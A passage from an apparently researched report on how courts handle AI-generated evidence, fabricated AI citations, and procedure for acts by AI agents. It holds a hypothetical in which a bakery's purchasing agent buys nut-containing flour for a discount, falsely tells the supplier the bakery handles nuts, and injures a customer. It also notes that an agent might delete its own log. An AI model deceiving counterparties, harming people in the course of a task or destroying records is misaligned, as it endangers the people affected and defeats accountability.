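In *United States v. Gogic*, a drug trafficking case from the same year, a federal trial judge in New York was stricter. The government offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from the encrypted network SkyECC, with only a certificate describing where the files came from. Defense experts argued that AI had probably helped create the spreadsheets. The judge refused to admit them without more evidence that they were accurate, even though the official question was whether they were authentic.

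AI-generated evidence can do harm long before trial. In *Gatlin v. Welle*, a man sued the St. Louis police after he was arrested and jailed largely because of a mistaken facial recognition match. In 2025 a federal judge let him pursue a claim that the department had failed to train its officers. A stricter evidence rule would not have prevented his arrest, although it might make prosecutors more cautious about relying on such matches.

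### What a study of Rule 901(b)(9) found

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the Texas Law Review essay, examines 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss authentication under that provision, including *Gafford* and *Gogic*. Twelve were in civil cases and seven in criminal cases. Courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of the 19.

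The party offering the evidence relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two cases. Usually the judge mentioned the rule as one possible method, or the other side argued that the party should have used it. Thirteen opinions also discussed the simpler method of calling a witness who knows what the item is.

Capra had been reluctant to abolish the provision because of electric scales and other simple machines, but the sample included none of them. Nearly all the evidence came from computers, phones, GPS devices and similar electronics, and the essay suggests that a knowledgeable witness could usually authenticate it without the provision.

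The study also found that several judges had read "accurate" as requiring reliability, as in *Gogic*. One court in Mississippi rejected certificates for location data from a UPS truck because they did not address the system's accuracy. So a judge who distrusts a machine's output can use Rule 901(b)(9) to exclude it, but that rule's standard of proof is lower than Rule 702's, and a defendant's protection depends heavily on the judge.

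Finding only nineteen opinions in more than six years does not mean that machine evidence is rare. Lawyers often agree that an item is authentic, and judges decide many objections aloud at trial. Neither would show up in a search of written opinions.

### Can people or software recognize a fake?

Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, the participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) gives the main results:

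| Type of item | Accuracy | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Images | At chance | Accepting fakes as genuine |
| Audio | At chance | Accepting fakes as genuine |
| Video | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fake |
| Text | Below chance | Dismissing genuine items as fake |

Legal training did not help. Confidence was little guide to accuracy, and participants were most confident about the type of item they judged worst.

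Courts can usually consider more than the item itself, such as testimony from the person who made a recording, the file's history and other evidence to compare it with. The experiment is therefore a poor estimate of how often a whole trial would reach the wrong answer, but it is strong evidence against expecting judges or jurors to tell whether an item is genuine just by looking and listening.

General-purpose chatbots are not much help at detecting AI-generated video. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, removed the watermarks from 20 videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and asked three chatbots about them. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. With the watermarks left in, the failure rates fell to 30%, 7.5% and zero. Every video was fake, so the test could not measure how often the chatbots would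 call a genuine video fake. Chatbots and video generators have both improved since, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

Specialized detectors do better in laboratory tests, but their accuracy falls on compressed files and on fakes made with unfamiliar techniques. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics expert, argued in *Forbes* in February 2026 that examiners should look at the device instead of the file. A genuine photo on a phone sits among thousands of others, with matching timestamps and system records. If a threatening message appears in a screenshot but not in the phone's message database, someone probably made it up. But a person can photograph an AI image on a screen, and the phone will record it as a new photo. Examiners also need access to the phone, which costs money and may require a court order.

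### The case for leaving the rules alone

The Justice Department, the most influential opponent of Rule 707, said in its written comment that there were only "a handful of anecdotal cases" and no demonstrated need for a rule. It also expected lawyers to fight strategically over particular tools, because a ruling against one program could affect many later prosecutions. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association thought it wiser to see what problems arose before adopting a rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggested that the delay might show whether the problem was big enough to justify one.

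The department also argued that judges could already exclude unreliable AI output under three existing rules. Capra took these in turn:

- **Rule 901(b)(9)** sets only the low bar for authenticity.
- **Rule 403** lets a judge exclude evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice substantially outweigh its value. But judges normally measure that value by assuming the evidence is true. In 2013 a federal appeals court held that a trial judge had been wrong to use Rule 403 to exclude a birth certificate he did not trust.
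- **Rule 611(a)** gives judges control over how lawyers question witnesses and present evidence. Capra had once collected 25 kinds of action that judges had taken under it, and none involved excluding evidence as unreliable.

Capra's argument is more convincing. *Gogic* shows that a judge can sometimes stretch the existing rules far enough, but the *Gafford* court was not obliged to stretch them. The department has a stronger case about frequency, since several civil lawyers told the committee they had never seen AI evidence offered without an expert.

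### The case for a reliability rule now

Lawyers who handle criminal cases gave the committee a different account. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote that prosecutors often introduce the results of investigative tools through police officers who cannot explain them, and that the available documents often come from the company that sells police the tool. The ACLU therefore wanted the rule to always require an expert, which is stricter than the committee's redraft.

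Owens, the federal public defender, added that companies may keep the workings of their programs secret. She warned that without a rule, judges could treat this secrecy as a reason to skip the reliability test, when it should make them more careful. A defendant also has less chance than a company to investigate a program before trial, and more to lose if the jury believes its output.

The New York City Bar Association's federal courts committee also supported adopting a rule now. It proposed adding to the rule's text the distinction between machines that measure and machines that draw inferences. It wanted the discovery rules to cover the data behind machine-generated evidence. It also asked how much variation a judge can accept if a chatbot answers the same question differently each time, a problem that *Weber* illustrates.

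Of the commenters who addressed timing, 24 wanted a rule now and 12 thought it premature. These counts don't measure how common the problem is, because the commenters chose to write in. Still, the evidence favors a reliability rule for criminal cases, because the law has a gap, there are reported examples, and the tools are already in use. The argument for waiting is stronger for civil cases.

Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor, have influenced both of the committee's projects. They distinguish "acknowledged" AI evidence from "unacknowledged", meaning possible deepfakes. For acknowledged evidence, they originally proposed amending Rule 901(b)(9) to require proof that the system was valid and reliable. They later supported Rule 707, and thought it would not lead to a long hearing in every case if judges ordered the parties to disclose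 AI evidence early.

Their original proposal for deepfakes would have let a judge admit a credibly challenged item only if its value as evidence outweighed the harm it could do to the challenger. That comparison is awkward because the item may be very valuable as evidence if it is genuine but has no value if it is fake, so the judge has to form a view on whether it is genuine before weighing anything. Under the committee's draft, the judge would more directly consider whether the item is probably authentic.

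### Treating AI statements as hearsay

Bellin, who earlier proposed a hearsay exception for text messages, now wants to extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. He thinks the existing rules can mostly handle AI, including forgeries, but he agrees that they leave a gap when a non-expert witness repeats an AI system's conclusion. No rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a person had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would usually keep it out. Under his proposal, summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), courts would use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit.

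The ChatGPT example supports Bellin's argument because Rule 707 might not cover it. An unsupported accusation may not count as the equivalent of expert testimony. Lawyers also raise hearsay objections every day, so they would need little training to use them against AI-generated evidence.

Furman's objection that nobody can cross-examine a machine is weaker than it was. Roth has pointed out that many AI systems can now answer questions, and the *Weber* court did question Copilot. But a chatbot's explanation of its answer may not describe how it produced that answer. The hearsay exceptions are a bigger difficulty. The exception for routine business records could work for an automated log that a company relies on daily, but the one for remarks made in the excitement of an event rests on a belief about human psychology and can't sensibly be applied to software. Bellin's approach would stop careless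 use of chatbots more neatly than Rule 707, but to decide whether a face match is accurate, a judge would still need to ask something like the questions in Rule 702.

### Who should decide whether a recording is real?

Law360 reported that the evidence committee at first thought federal courts had dealt adequately with forgeries for years. Edward Cheng, who co-wrote the 2005 study of *Frye* and *Daubert*, still sees no need for a special rule. He argues that people trust video because it used to be hard to fake, and that as fakes spread, jurors will trust it less and pay more attention to the person who vouches for it. He adds that jurors also overrate eyewitnesses, and that courts generally deal with this through cross-examination, expert evidence and occasional warnings from the judge.

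Capra answers that jurors could be fooled for years before they adjust, and that general suspicion would fall on genuine videos as well as fake ones. The detection experiment supports the second point, since participants already tended to dismiss genuine videos.

The experiment confirms Delfino's premise that jurors cannot reliably detect deepfakes, but it weakens her case for having judges decide authenticity, because people with legal training did no better. Judges still have a procedural advantage. Before trial, they can order a party to hand over the original phone, hear from a forensic expert and require proof of where a file came from, all without the jury seeing a recording it may be unable to forget.

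Wang, Cerrone and Sevier reach a similar position. They would require the party offering an item to prove that it is probably authentic once the challenger gives a specific reason to suspect AI. This initial burden is lighter than the one in Draft Rule 901(c), which requires the challenger to present evidence of fabrication. They also want judges to routinely use file histories, technical screening and expert help, without letting any single tool decide the result.

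The evidence is strongest for that last recommendation, and judges can follow it now without an amendment. But under the present federal rules, they cannot exclude a recording merely because they think it is probably fake. *Burnley* suggests that this limit already matters in some cases. Raising the standard would also make it harder to admit genuine recordings that have no surviving original. For example, a tenant who has only a forwarded copy of a landlord's threatening voicemail might be unable to prove that it is real.

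## Who has acted while the federal rules have not changed?

Individual judges acted fastest. In May 2023, within four weeks of the court order that exposed the invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca*, a Texas judge began requiring lawyers to check anything AI had drafted. States and other countries have since issued rules for filings and policies for court staff, and have set up several study committees. Most of this work concerns what lawyers file, which existing rules already covered. Louisiana has had a binding rule on AI-altered evidence since August 2025, but it governs lawyers' conduct and does not change the test for admitting an exhibit.

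### Standing orders after *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in a New York state court over an injury. Avianca moved the case to federal court, where Mata's lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Avianca's lawyers questioned the citations in a letter dated April 26, 2023, according to McGuireWoods' *Texas Judge's Mandate on Generative Artificial Intelligence Provides Lawyers Job Security*. On May 4 the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to explain themselves.

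Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Texas, issued the first standing order on AI on May 30. A standing order sets requirements for everyone who appears before a particular judge. Starr's order required lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked the AI's language against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* reproduced the order the same day.

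Other judges set different requirements. The next day Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Chicago, told lawyers to disclose which AI tool they had used and how, according to Perkins Coie. Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade asked lawyers to identify every passage that AI had helped to draft, and to certify that they had not disclosed confidential information to the tool. Ropes & Gray's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* counted four judges with such orders in August 2023. By the following February there were 23 orders, from about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges (Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*).

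Judges could act this quickly because they need nobody's approval to set conditions for filings in their own cases. But the national Evidence Rules bind every federal trial court, so a judge who thinks the standard for authenticating a recording is too low cannot raise it by standing order.

### How courts used Rule 11

Courts could already punish invented citations under Rule 11 of the Civil Rules. Under the rule, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. In *Mata*, Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023, after finding that the two lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and misled him.

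Judges usually start with an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to explain why they should not be penalized. After the lawyer answers, the judge can impose a fine, make the lawyer pay the other side's costs, or refer the matter to a disciplinary body. Appeals courts have similar powers under the Appellate Rules, and every federal court has some inherent authority to punish abuse.

In November 2023 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, known as the Fifth Circuit, proposed a rule much like Starr's order. It would have required lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Thirteen judges, professors and lawyers sent comments, and many of them thought the rule unnecessary because lawyers already had to be accurate. In June 2024 the court dropped the proposal and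 posted a reminder of the existing duty instead.

Twenty months later the same court was dealing with a brief that contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The lawyer, Heather Hersh, was appealing a penalty against a colleague for failing to investigate a client's claims. She first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and admitted to using AI only when the court asked her directly. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, ordered her to pay $2,500 and wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". (Jennifer Walker Elrod is the court's chief judge.)

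The court had decided in 2024 that existing rules were enough to deter such misconduct, and its own opinion is evidence that they weren't. The rejected certificate might not have worked either, since a lawyer who evades a court's questions about AI might also sign a form without checking anything. Elrod's list of similar cases within the circuit includes one from November 2024 in the Eastern District of Texas, which already had a local rule on AI.

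### Have sanctions reduced the number of invented citations?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the most widely used count of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material. His database had 2,334 cases worldwide on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most cases are about fake citations, and some did not lead to a penalty. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, found 1,492 US cases in the database in October. People without lawyers accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587.

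The early penalties plainly did not stop the growth. Using the same database, Langham (2026) counted 11 US cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in roughly the first seven months of 2026. In early 2025 a federal court in Indiana was already justifying a heavier penalty on the ground that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct", a passage quoted in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

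The worldwide figures have recently begun to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. The latest numbers will rise, because he keeps finding older decisions. His total grew by 150 between October 10 and November 23, but only 117 of his cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions are from before October. The drop since the first quarter may be real, but it is probably smaller than it looks.

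Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models. Penalties are another possible cause, since they grew sharply just before it. US courts imposed at least $145,000 in penalties in the first quarter of 2026, most of it in one Oregon case, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026). If fear of penalties were the main reason, cases involving lawyers should have fallen faster than those involving people without lawyers, who seldom face large fines. Nobody appears to have published that comparison by quarter.

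The counts have other weaknesses as a measure of deterrence. Far more lawyers use AI than in 2023, so the share of AI-assisted filings with fake citations could have fallen even as the number of such filings rose. The errors are also becoming harder to spot. Elrod noted that courts now often see false quotations attributed to real cases, and checking only that the case exists would not catch these.

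Enforcement is also patchy. By Langham's figures, judges imposed monetary sanctions in about 19% of the US cases from 2025 (97 of 524) but only about 9% of those from 2026 (58 of 668), though some of the 2026 cases may still end in a fine. Lawyers who had to pay owed a median of $3,000, according to Vaquill, which is a small amount for a firm that saves many hours by skipping the checks. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reported that judges in New York's state courts have avoided big fines for people without lawyers. That leniency is understandable, but about 60% of the US cases involve such people.

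### Which states have binding rules on AI evidence?

Louisiana now requires lawyers to use "reasonable diligence" to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. The duty covers manipulation they should have discovered as well as manipulation they knew about (Mondaq's *AI Meets the Courtroom* (2025)). The legislature included this duty in House Bill 178, a routine revision of the state's civil procedure code. The governor signed the bill on June 11, 2025, and it took effect on August 1 (Louisiana Legislature's *HB178* (2025)).

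According to official comments from the Louisiana State Law Institute, which recommended the bill, the article covers AI used to alter an original item or to generate evidence. In the bakery case, a Louisiana lawyer who received the manager's voicemail as a forwarded audio file might need to ask where the original was. But if the warehouse company challenged the recording, the new article would set no standard for how sure the judge must be that it was genuine. The duty also falls on attorneys, so it does little about a fake offered by someone without a lawyer.

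California's main court rule on AI, Rule 10.430, governs the courts' own use of it. The rule, in effect since September 2025, requires any court that lets its judges or staff use generative AI for court work to adopt a policy on that use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that year, SB 11, that would have required the state's Judicial Council to study AI evidence and develop any rules judges needed to assess it.

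The Utah Supreme Court Rules of Evidence Committee has followed the federal drafts closely. In November 2024 its chair told members that federal rulemakers were working on "expedited changes" for AI. By January 2025, before the federal committee had voted to publish anything, Utah's committee had drafted its own versions of Rules 707 and 901, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2025).

But a small state committee is not always quicker. The same papers show that Utah's members had discussed an amendment on incomplete statements at about 22 meetings since October 2018, and recommended text that copied the federal rule word for word. They had also put off a change to a hearsay rule until more federal case law developed. A state that relies on federal work can be delayed when that work is slow.

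Illinois has chosen to study AI further. On November 24, 2026, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an 18-member standing committee on AI, led by a retired judge who had co-chaired the court's earlier task force. The committee will examine privacy, security, training and ways to streamline court work, and send recommendations to the court. Its announced duties do not include evidence rules. The state's existing policy allows AI in court proceedings with safeguards but does not set a test for admitting AI output.

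Florida has the strongest new rule on filings. On May 28, 2026, its Supreme Court adopted a rule requiring everyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, to represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule was due to take effect on June 15, 18 days later (Ambrogi 2026, *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule*). The court adopted it without first asking for comments, but accepted them until August 11. Possible penalties include contempt and dismissal of the case.

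### Ontario and England

Ontario's rules on AI evidence may become the closest foreign equivalent to what the federal committee has been trying to write. The province's Civil Rules Committee consulted lawyers on a draft in 2025, revised it heavily and sent it to the attorney general. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, expected the new text in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

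One part of the draft covers evidence that a party acknowledges came from AI. A judge could ask that party to identify the system, its training data and the prompts it was given, and to show that the output is valid and reliable. Lauwers gave the example of an employer who asks an AI system to compare a worker's *lack* of productivity with that of colleagues. A neutral question about productivity would get a materially different answer. Because prompts may reveal legal strategy, the draft would not force a party to disclose them, but a judge could exclude the evidence if the party refused.

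The other part covers deepfakes and other undisclosed AI material. Once a judge found that an item was AI-generated and that the party had not disclosed this, the item would be presumptively inadmissible. This is strict, but the judge must first find that the item came from AI, which is the hardest thing to establish. Draft Rule 901(c) would address that difficulty more directly by requiring the party offering the item to prove, after a credible challenge, that it is probably authentic.

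England and Wales have relied mainly on guidance and existing powers. Senior judges gave the judiciary guidance on AI in December 2023, and in June 2025 the High Court warned lawyers that citing fake cases could lead to contempt proceedings, but the problem has continued. *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 cases in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Matthew Lee, 2026), a barrister's count for the whole UK, reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October 2026.

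A rule about lawyers' citations would not have covered one English case, in which a police officer used AI to write a victim statement that contained no legal citations. The officer put a transcript of interviews with the mother in an assault case into Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a statement that would "achieve the highest sentence". The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but left the offender's four-year sentence in place.

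| Body | Noticed the problem | Acted | Result | Binding evidence rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Starr, Texas | May 2023 | May 30, 2023 | Certificate for filings | No |
| Fifth Circuit | 2023 | June 2024 | Dropped its proposed rule | No |
| Louisiana | By spring 2025 | August 1, 2025 | Duty to verify evidence | Yes, for lawyers' conduct |
| California | By 2024 | September 2025 | Policies for courts' own AI use | No |
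| Utah | November 2024 | January 2025 | Draft Rules 707 and 901 | No, drafts only |
| Florida | By early 2026 | June 15, 2026 | Certificate for citations | No |
| Illinois | By 2025 | November 24, 2026 | Standing committee | No |
| Ontario | By 2025 | Text expected November 2026 | Draft civil rules | Not when drafted |
| England and Wales | 2023 | December 2023 | Guidance for judges | No |

The dates in the second column are mostly the earliest public sign of interest, so some of these bodies may have been slower than they look. Even so, it is fairly clear that people who could act alone responded fastest, mostly by restating a duty that already existed. Bodies that tried to write new evidence law took longer and have produced less.

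### What the patchwork cost

A lawyer with cases before several federal judges may have to follow several sets of instructions on AI. Ballard Spahr (2024) found that some orders required disclosure, some required a certificate, and others required both or neither. Judge Iain Johnston in Illinois only reminded lawyers of their existing duties, while Vaden wanted them to mark the passages AI had helped to write. Ropes & Gray's online tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, labels 145 entries as requiring disclosure or verification and five as prohibiting AI.

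Lawyers can also face several layers of requirements within one court. A judge in the Eastern District of Texas added a certificate requirement on top of the district's own AI rule, which supplements Rule 11. By contrast, Judge Leonie Brinkema said in June 2026 that the Alexandria division of the Eastern District of Virginia did not plan to issue AI orders, but that lawyers who cite nonexistent cases should expect sanctions (Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* (2026)). Lawyers there have fewer rules to check, but the penalty for citing a fake case can still be just as heavy.

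Some orders were also badly worded or soon out of date. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) points out that many orders refer to "AI" where the judges meant generative AI. For decades, legal research services have used other kinds of AI to rank search results, so an order to disclose any use of AI could cover almost every brief.

Starr's order has become outdated in a different way. It named three AI tools, and Google renamed one of them, Bard, within nine months. More importantly, the order treated traditional legal databases as the safe place to check AI's work, and the companies that run them now sell generative AI too. In April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a tool from Westlaw's owner, a federal appeals court warned that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers. A lawyer who relied on an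 AI summary inside such a service might honestly believe that she had complied with Starr's order.

Despite these drawbacks, the early orders promptly warned lawyers when many did not know that chatbots invent cases. It is hard to argue that lawyers still needed that warning in 2026. Canadian courts have also tried disclosure requirements, fines and costs orders, yet National Magazine's *The Missing Defendant in Canada's Fictitious Case Law Crisis* (2026) counted 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026 and described the problem as getting worse.

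### What federal rulemakers can learn

The orders did give rulemakers an easy way to test several approaches, much as local rules on electronic discovery had done before 2006. Florida has already used that experience. Its Supreme Court adopted the statewide rule mainly to replace differing local orders, and its chief justice separately overrode the orders that required AI disclosures or certificates. In *Administrative Order No. 26-24* (2026), Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit then rescinded an order it had issued earlier the same year.

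The day after Florida acted, Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Jacksonville, asked the federal rulemakers to add the same words to Rule 11. In *Rules Suggestion*, Barksdale (2026) hoped this would prevent more standing orders from judges who saw a gap in the rule. She also suggested that the committee read the comments Florida was collecting. In *Harboring No Hallucinations*, Rodriguez (2026) also proposes amending Rule 11 for generative AI.

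Critics of Florida's rule make the same objection that defeated the Fifth Circuit's proposal. A columnist for the NY Daily Record (2026) found it surreal that a court had to tell lawyers to cite real cases. The duty is not new, but a uniform rule could be useful if it replaced dozens of inconsistent ones. Barksdale's text would not replace them by itself. Federal judges may regulate practice in their own courtrooms in any way consistent with the national rules, so a judge could keep asking for extra disclosures unless the amendment prohibited them. Florida needed a second order to remove its local requirements.

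The rulemakers have much less outside experience with AI evidence. They can learn from Louisiana's courts what "reasonable diligence" means for a lawyer with a suspicious video, but not whether judges should apply a stricter test before a jury sees the video. Ontario's rules would be more useful on that question if they take effect and judges start applying them before the federal committee settles its own text.

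## Can existing procedure deal with acts carried out by AI agents?

Courts can use their ordinary powers to obtain most of the records an AI agent leaves behind. But they have no settled way to treat the agent's words, and the law on knowledge and intent is designed for decisions made by people. The evidence committee's drafts on AI offer little help because they deal with AI output that a party offers as proof of something else, such as who committed a robbery. In a case about an agent, the dispute is over what the AI system itself did, such as buying something, sending a message or entering another company's computers. The court must establish what happened and who is responsible.

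### An order that nobody read

Suppose the bakery lets an AI agent reorder its ingredients and tells it to keep costs down. The agent finds a new supplier and buys a cheaper flour that contains ground hazelnuts. The supplier asks whether the bakery can handle nuts, and the agent replies that it can. The bakery sells its bread as nut-free, and nobody there notices the change until a customer from another state ends up in intensive care. The customer sues in federal court. In its log, the agent wrote that the flour contains hazelnuts but the discount ends at midnight.

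The customer cannot sue the agent, because Civil Rule 17 leaves the capacity to be sued mostly to state law, and no state treats software as a legal person. She can sue the bakery, and perhaps the supplier, the company that sold the agent, and the developer of the AI model inside it. Her complaint must contain enough facts to make each claim plausible. This is easy for the claim against the bakery, because the bread had nuts in it, but much harder for the claim against the developer, because the developer has most of the information about how the agent works.

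The law is clearer on the supplier's claim for payment. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can act "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side may prove in any manner. The drafters foresaw software that learns and acts autonomously, and their official comment leaves courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. The statute doesn't settle whether the bakery must pay for something it had told the agent never to buy, and it doesn't cover the customer's injuries.

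Companies have had little success arguing that their software is a separate actor. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. The closest US ruling concerns Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's equivalent. Amazon complained that the assistant broke its terms and did not identify itself as AI, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

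In March 2026 the trial judge found "strong evidence" of a violation and barred the assistant from Amazon's systems (Jones Day, 2026). On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated that order. It held that, on these facts, the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website. Ropes & Gray (2026) described the question as new. The court reasoned that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on directions from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). The ruling was preliminary, and the case went back to the trial court.

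That reasoning fits a shopper who asks for a particular item better than it fits the bakery, whose owner never directed the agent to this supplier. It fits even less well when an agent does something no user requested. The dispute also showed that it can be hard to prove who or what acted. Perplexity had chosen not to send a "user-agent string", a short piece of text that would have shown Amazon that an AI agent was active (SCC Online, 2026). Without one, the supplier's records might not show whether a person or a program placed the bakery's order.

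### Getting the agent's records

When the customer's lawyer writes to the bakery, it must start keeping relevant records if it has not already. In this case they include:

- the owner's instructions to the agent and any spending limits;
- the messages between the agent and the supplier;
- the log of each page the agent opened and each action it took;
- its written reasoning, and any notes it saved for later sessions;
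- the version of the model and the developer's own instructions to it.

Much of this may be on the software company's servers, and the company may delete it on a schedule. Civil Rule 34 lets the customer demand only what the bakery has in its "possession, custody, or control". To get the rest, she must subpoena the software company under Rule 45 or add it as a defendant. The developer may also retire the model. Her expert then could not run the same agent again to see how often it buys hazelnut flour, even if every log survived. Courts have not settled whether the duty to preserve evidence includes keeping an outdated model in working order.

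Rule 37(e) fits badly if the agent deletes its own log, because the most severe penalties depend on the party's intent. If nobody at the bakery knew about the deletion, the judge might order milder measures but probably could not tell jurors to presume that the log was unfavorable. If a human purchasing manager destroyed the same log to protect the bakery, the bakery would face a much greater risk of the severe penalties.

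The existing rules have worked for logs that a company controls. In May 2025, in copyright suits by The New York Times and others, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all the ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the district judge upheld the order. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. Wang later ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

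The judges needed no new rule for any of this, but they had to balance the publishers' needs against the privacy of millions of users who were not parties to the suits. An agent's log could be more sensitive than a chat because it may contain the emails and account pages the agent opened for its owner.

### Whose words are they?

The order for flour is not hearsay, because words that form a contract have legal effect whether or not they are true. The agent's reasoning about hazelnuts is harder to classify, because the customer wants jurors to accept it as an accurate record of the information the agent had.

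Evidence Rule 801 defines a statement as an assertion by a person. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit held that a labeled marker Google Earth had automatically placed on a map was not hearsay, because no person had made the assertion. Under that approach, the customer can use the agent's reasoning once she shows that the log is genuine. Anything a person wrote to the agent, such as the supplier's description of the flour, is still subject to the hearsay rule.

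She would get much the same result by a different route if the purchasing manager were human. Rule 801(d)(2) lets a party use statements that the opponent's agent or employee made about matters within the job. But "agent" in that rule has a legal meaning that predates AI. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of the case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, which cannot be agents in this sense.

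The bakery generally could not use its own manager's email to prove that he had checked the flour for nuts. But if the AI agent's words are not hearsay, the hearsay rule would not stop the bakery from offering a log entry that recorded such a check, and the customer could not cross-examine the agent about it. Bellin's proposal to treat AI statements as hearsay would remove this advantage, but courts would then have to treat the agent like an employee under Rule 801(d)(2) to admit the customer's evidence. Proposed Rule 707 might not apply, because a note on why an agent placed an order isn't obviously equivalent to expert testimony.

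### Asking an AI for legal advice

After the customer falls ill, the owner might ask the agent why it bought the flour and whether she could be sued. Two federal rulings from February 2026 support different conclusions about whether the customer's lawyer could obtain the agent's answers.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a man facing fraud charges used the chatbot Claude to prepare material about his defense, which he later gave to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that attorney-client privilege did not protect the material, because Claude is not a lawyer and its developer's privacy policy undermined any expectation of confidentiality. Rakoff also declined to treat it as work product, the protection for documents prepared for a lawsuit, because the lawyers had not asked for it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer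 hand over her ChatGPT conversations about her case. He treated them as work product and reasoned that giving information to a chatbot is not like giving it to an opponent.

Part of the difference is that the Michigan plaintiff was acting as her own lawyer. Civil Rule 26(b)(3) also protects material that a party prepares for litigation, which may help the bakery's owner if the customer sues. The rule would not protect the log of the original purchase, because nobody created it for litigation.

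An agent can also disclose privileged advice from a real lawyer. If the bakery's agent attached a lawyer's letter to a message to the supplier, Evidence Rule 502 would not preserve the privilege, because its protection for accidental disclosures covers only those made in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency. A court would have to apply the older case law on waiver, which developed in cases about human carelessness.

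### Who can explain why the agent acted?

Under Evidence Rule 602, an ordinary witness can testify only from personal knowledge. The owner can describe her instructions, and an engineer can describe how the developer trained the model, but neither saw the agent choose the flour. Civil Rule 30(b)(6) requires a company to send a representative to testify to the information reasonably available to it. The bakery's representative might be able to read out the log but not explain it.

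An expert could run the agent several hundred times, changing one detail at a time. If it bought the hazelnut flour in 60% of runs with the discount and 5% without it, jurors would have good reason to think the discount influenced the purchase. Such tests are probably better evidence than the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the decision. The expert would have to satisfy Rule 702, and the other side would ask whether the tests matched the conditions that night.

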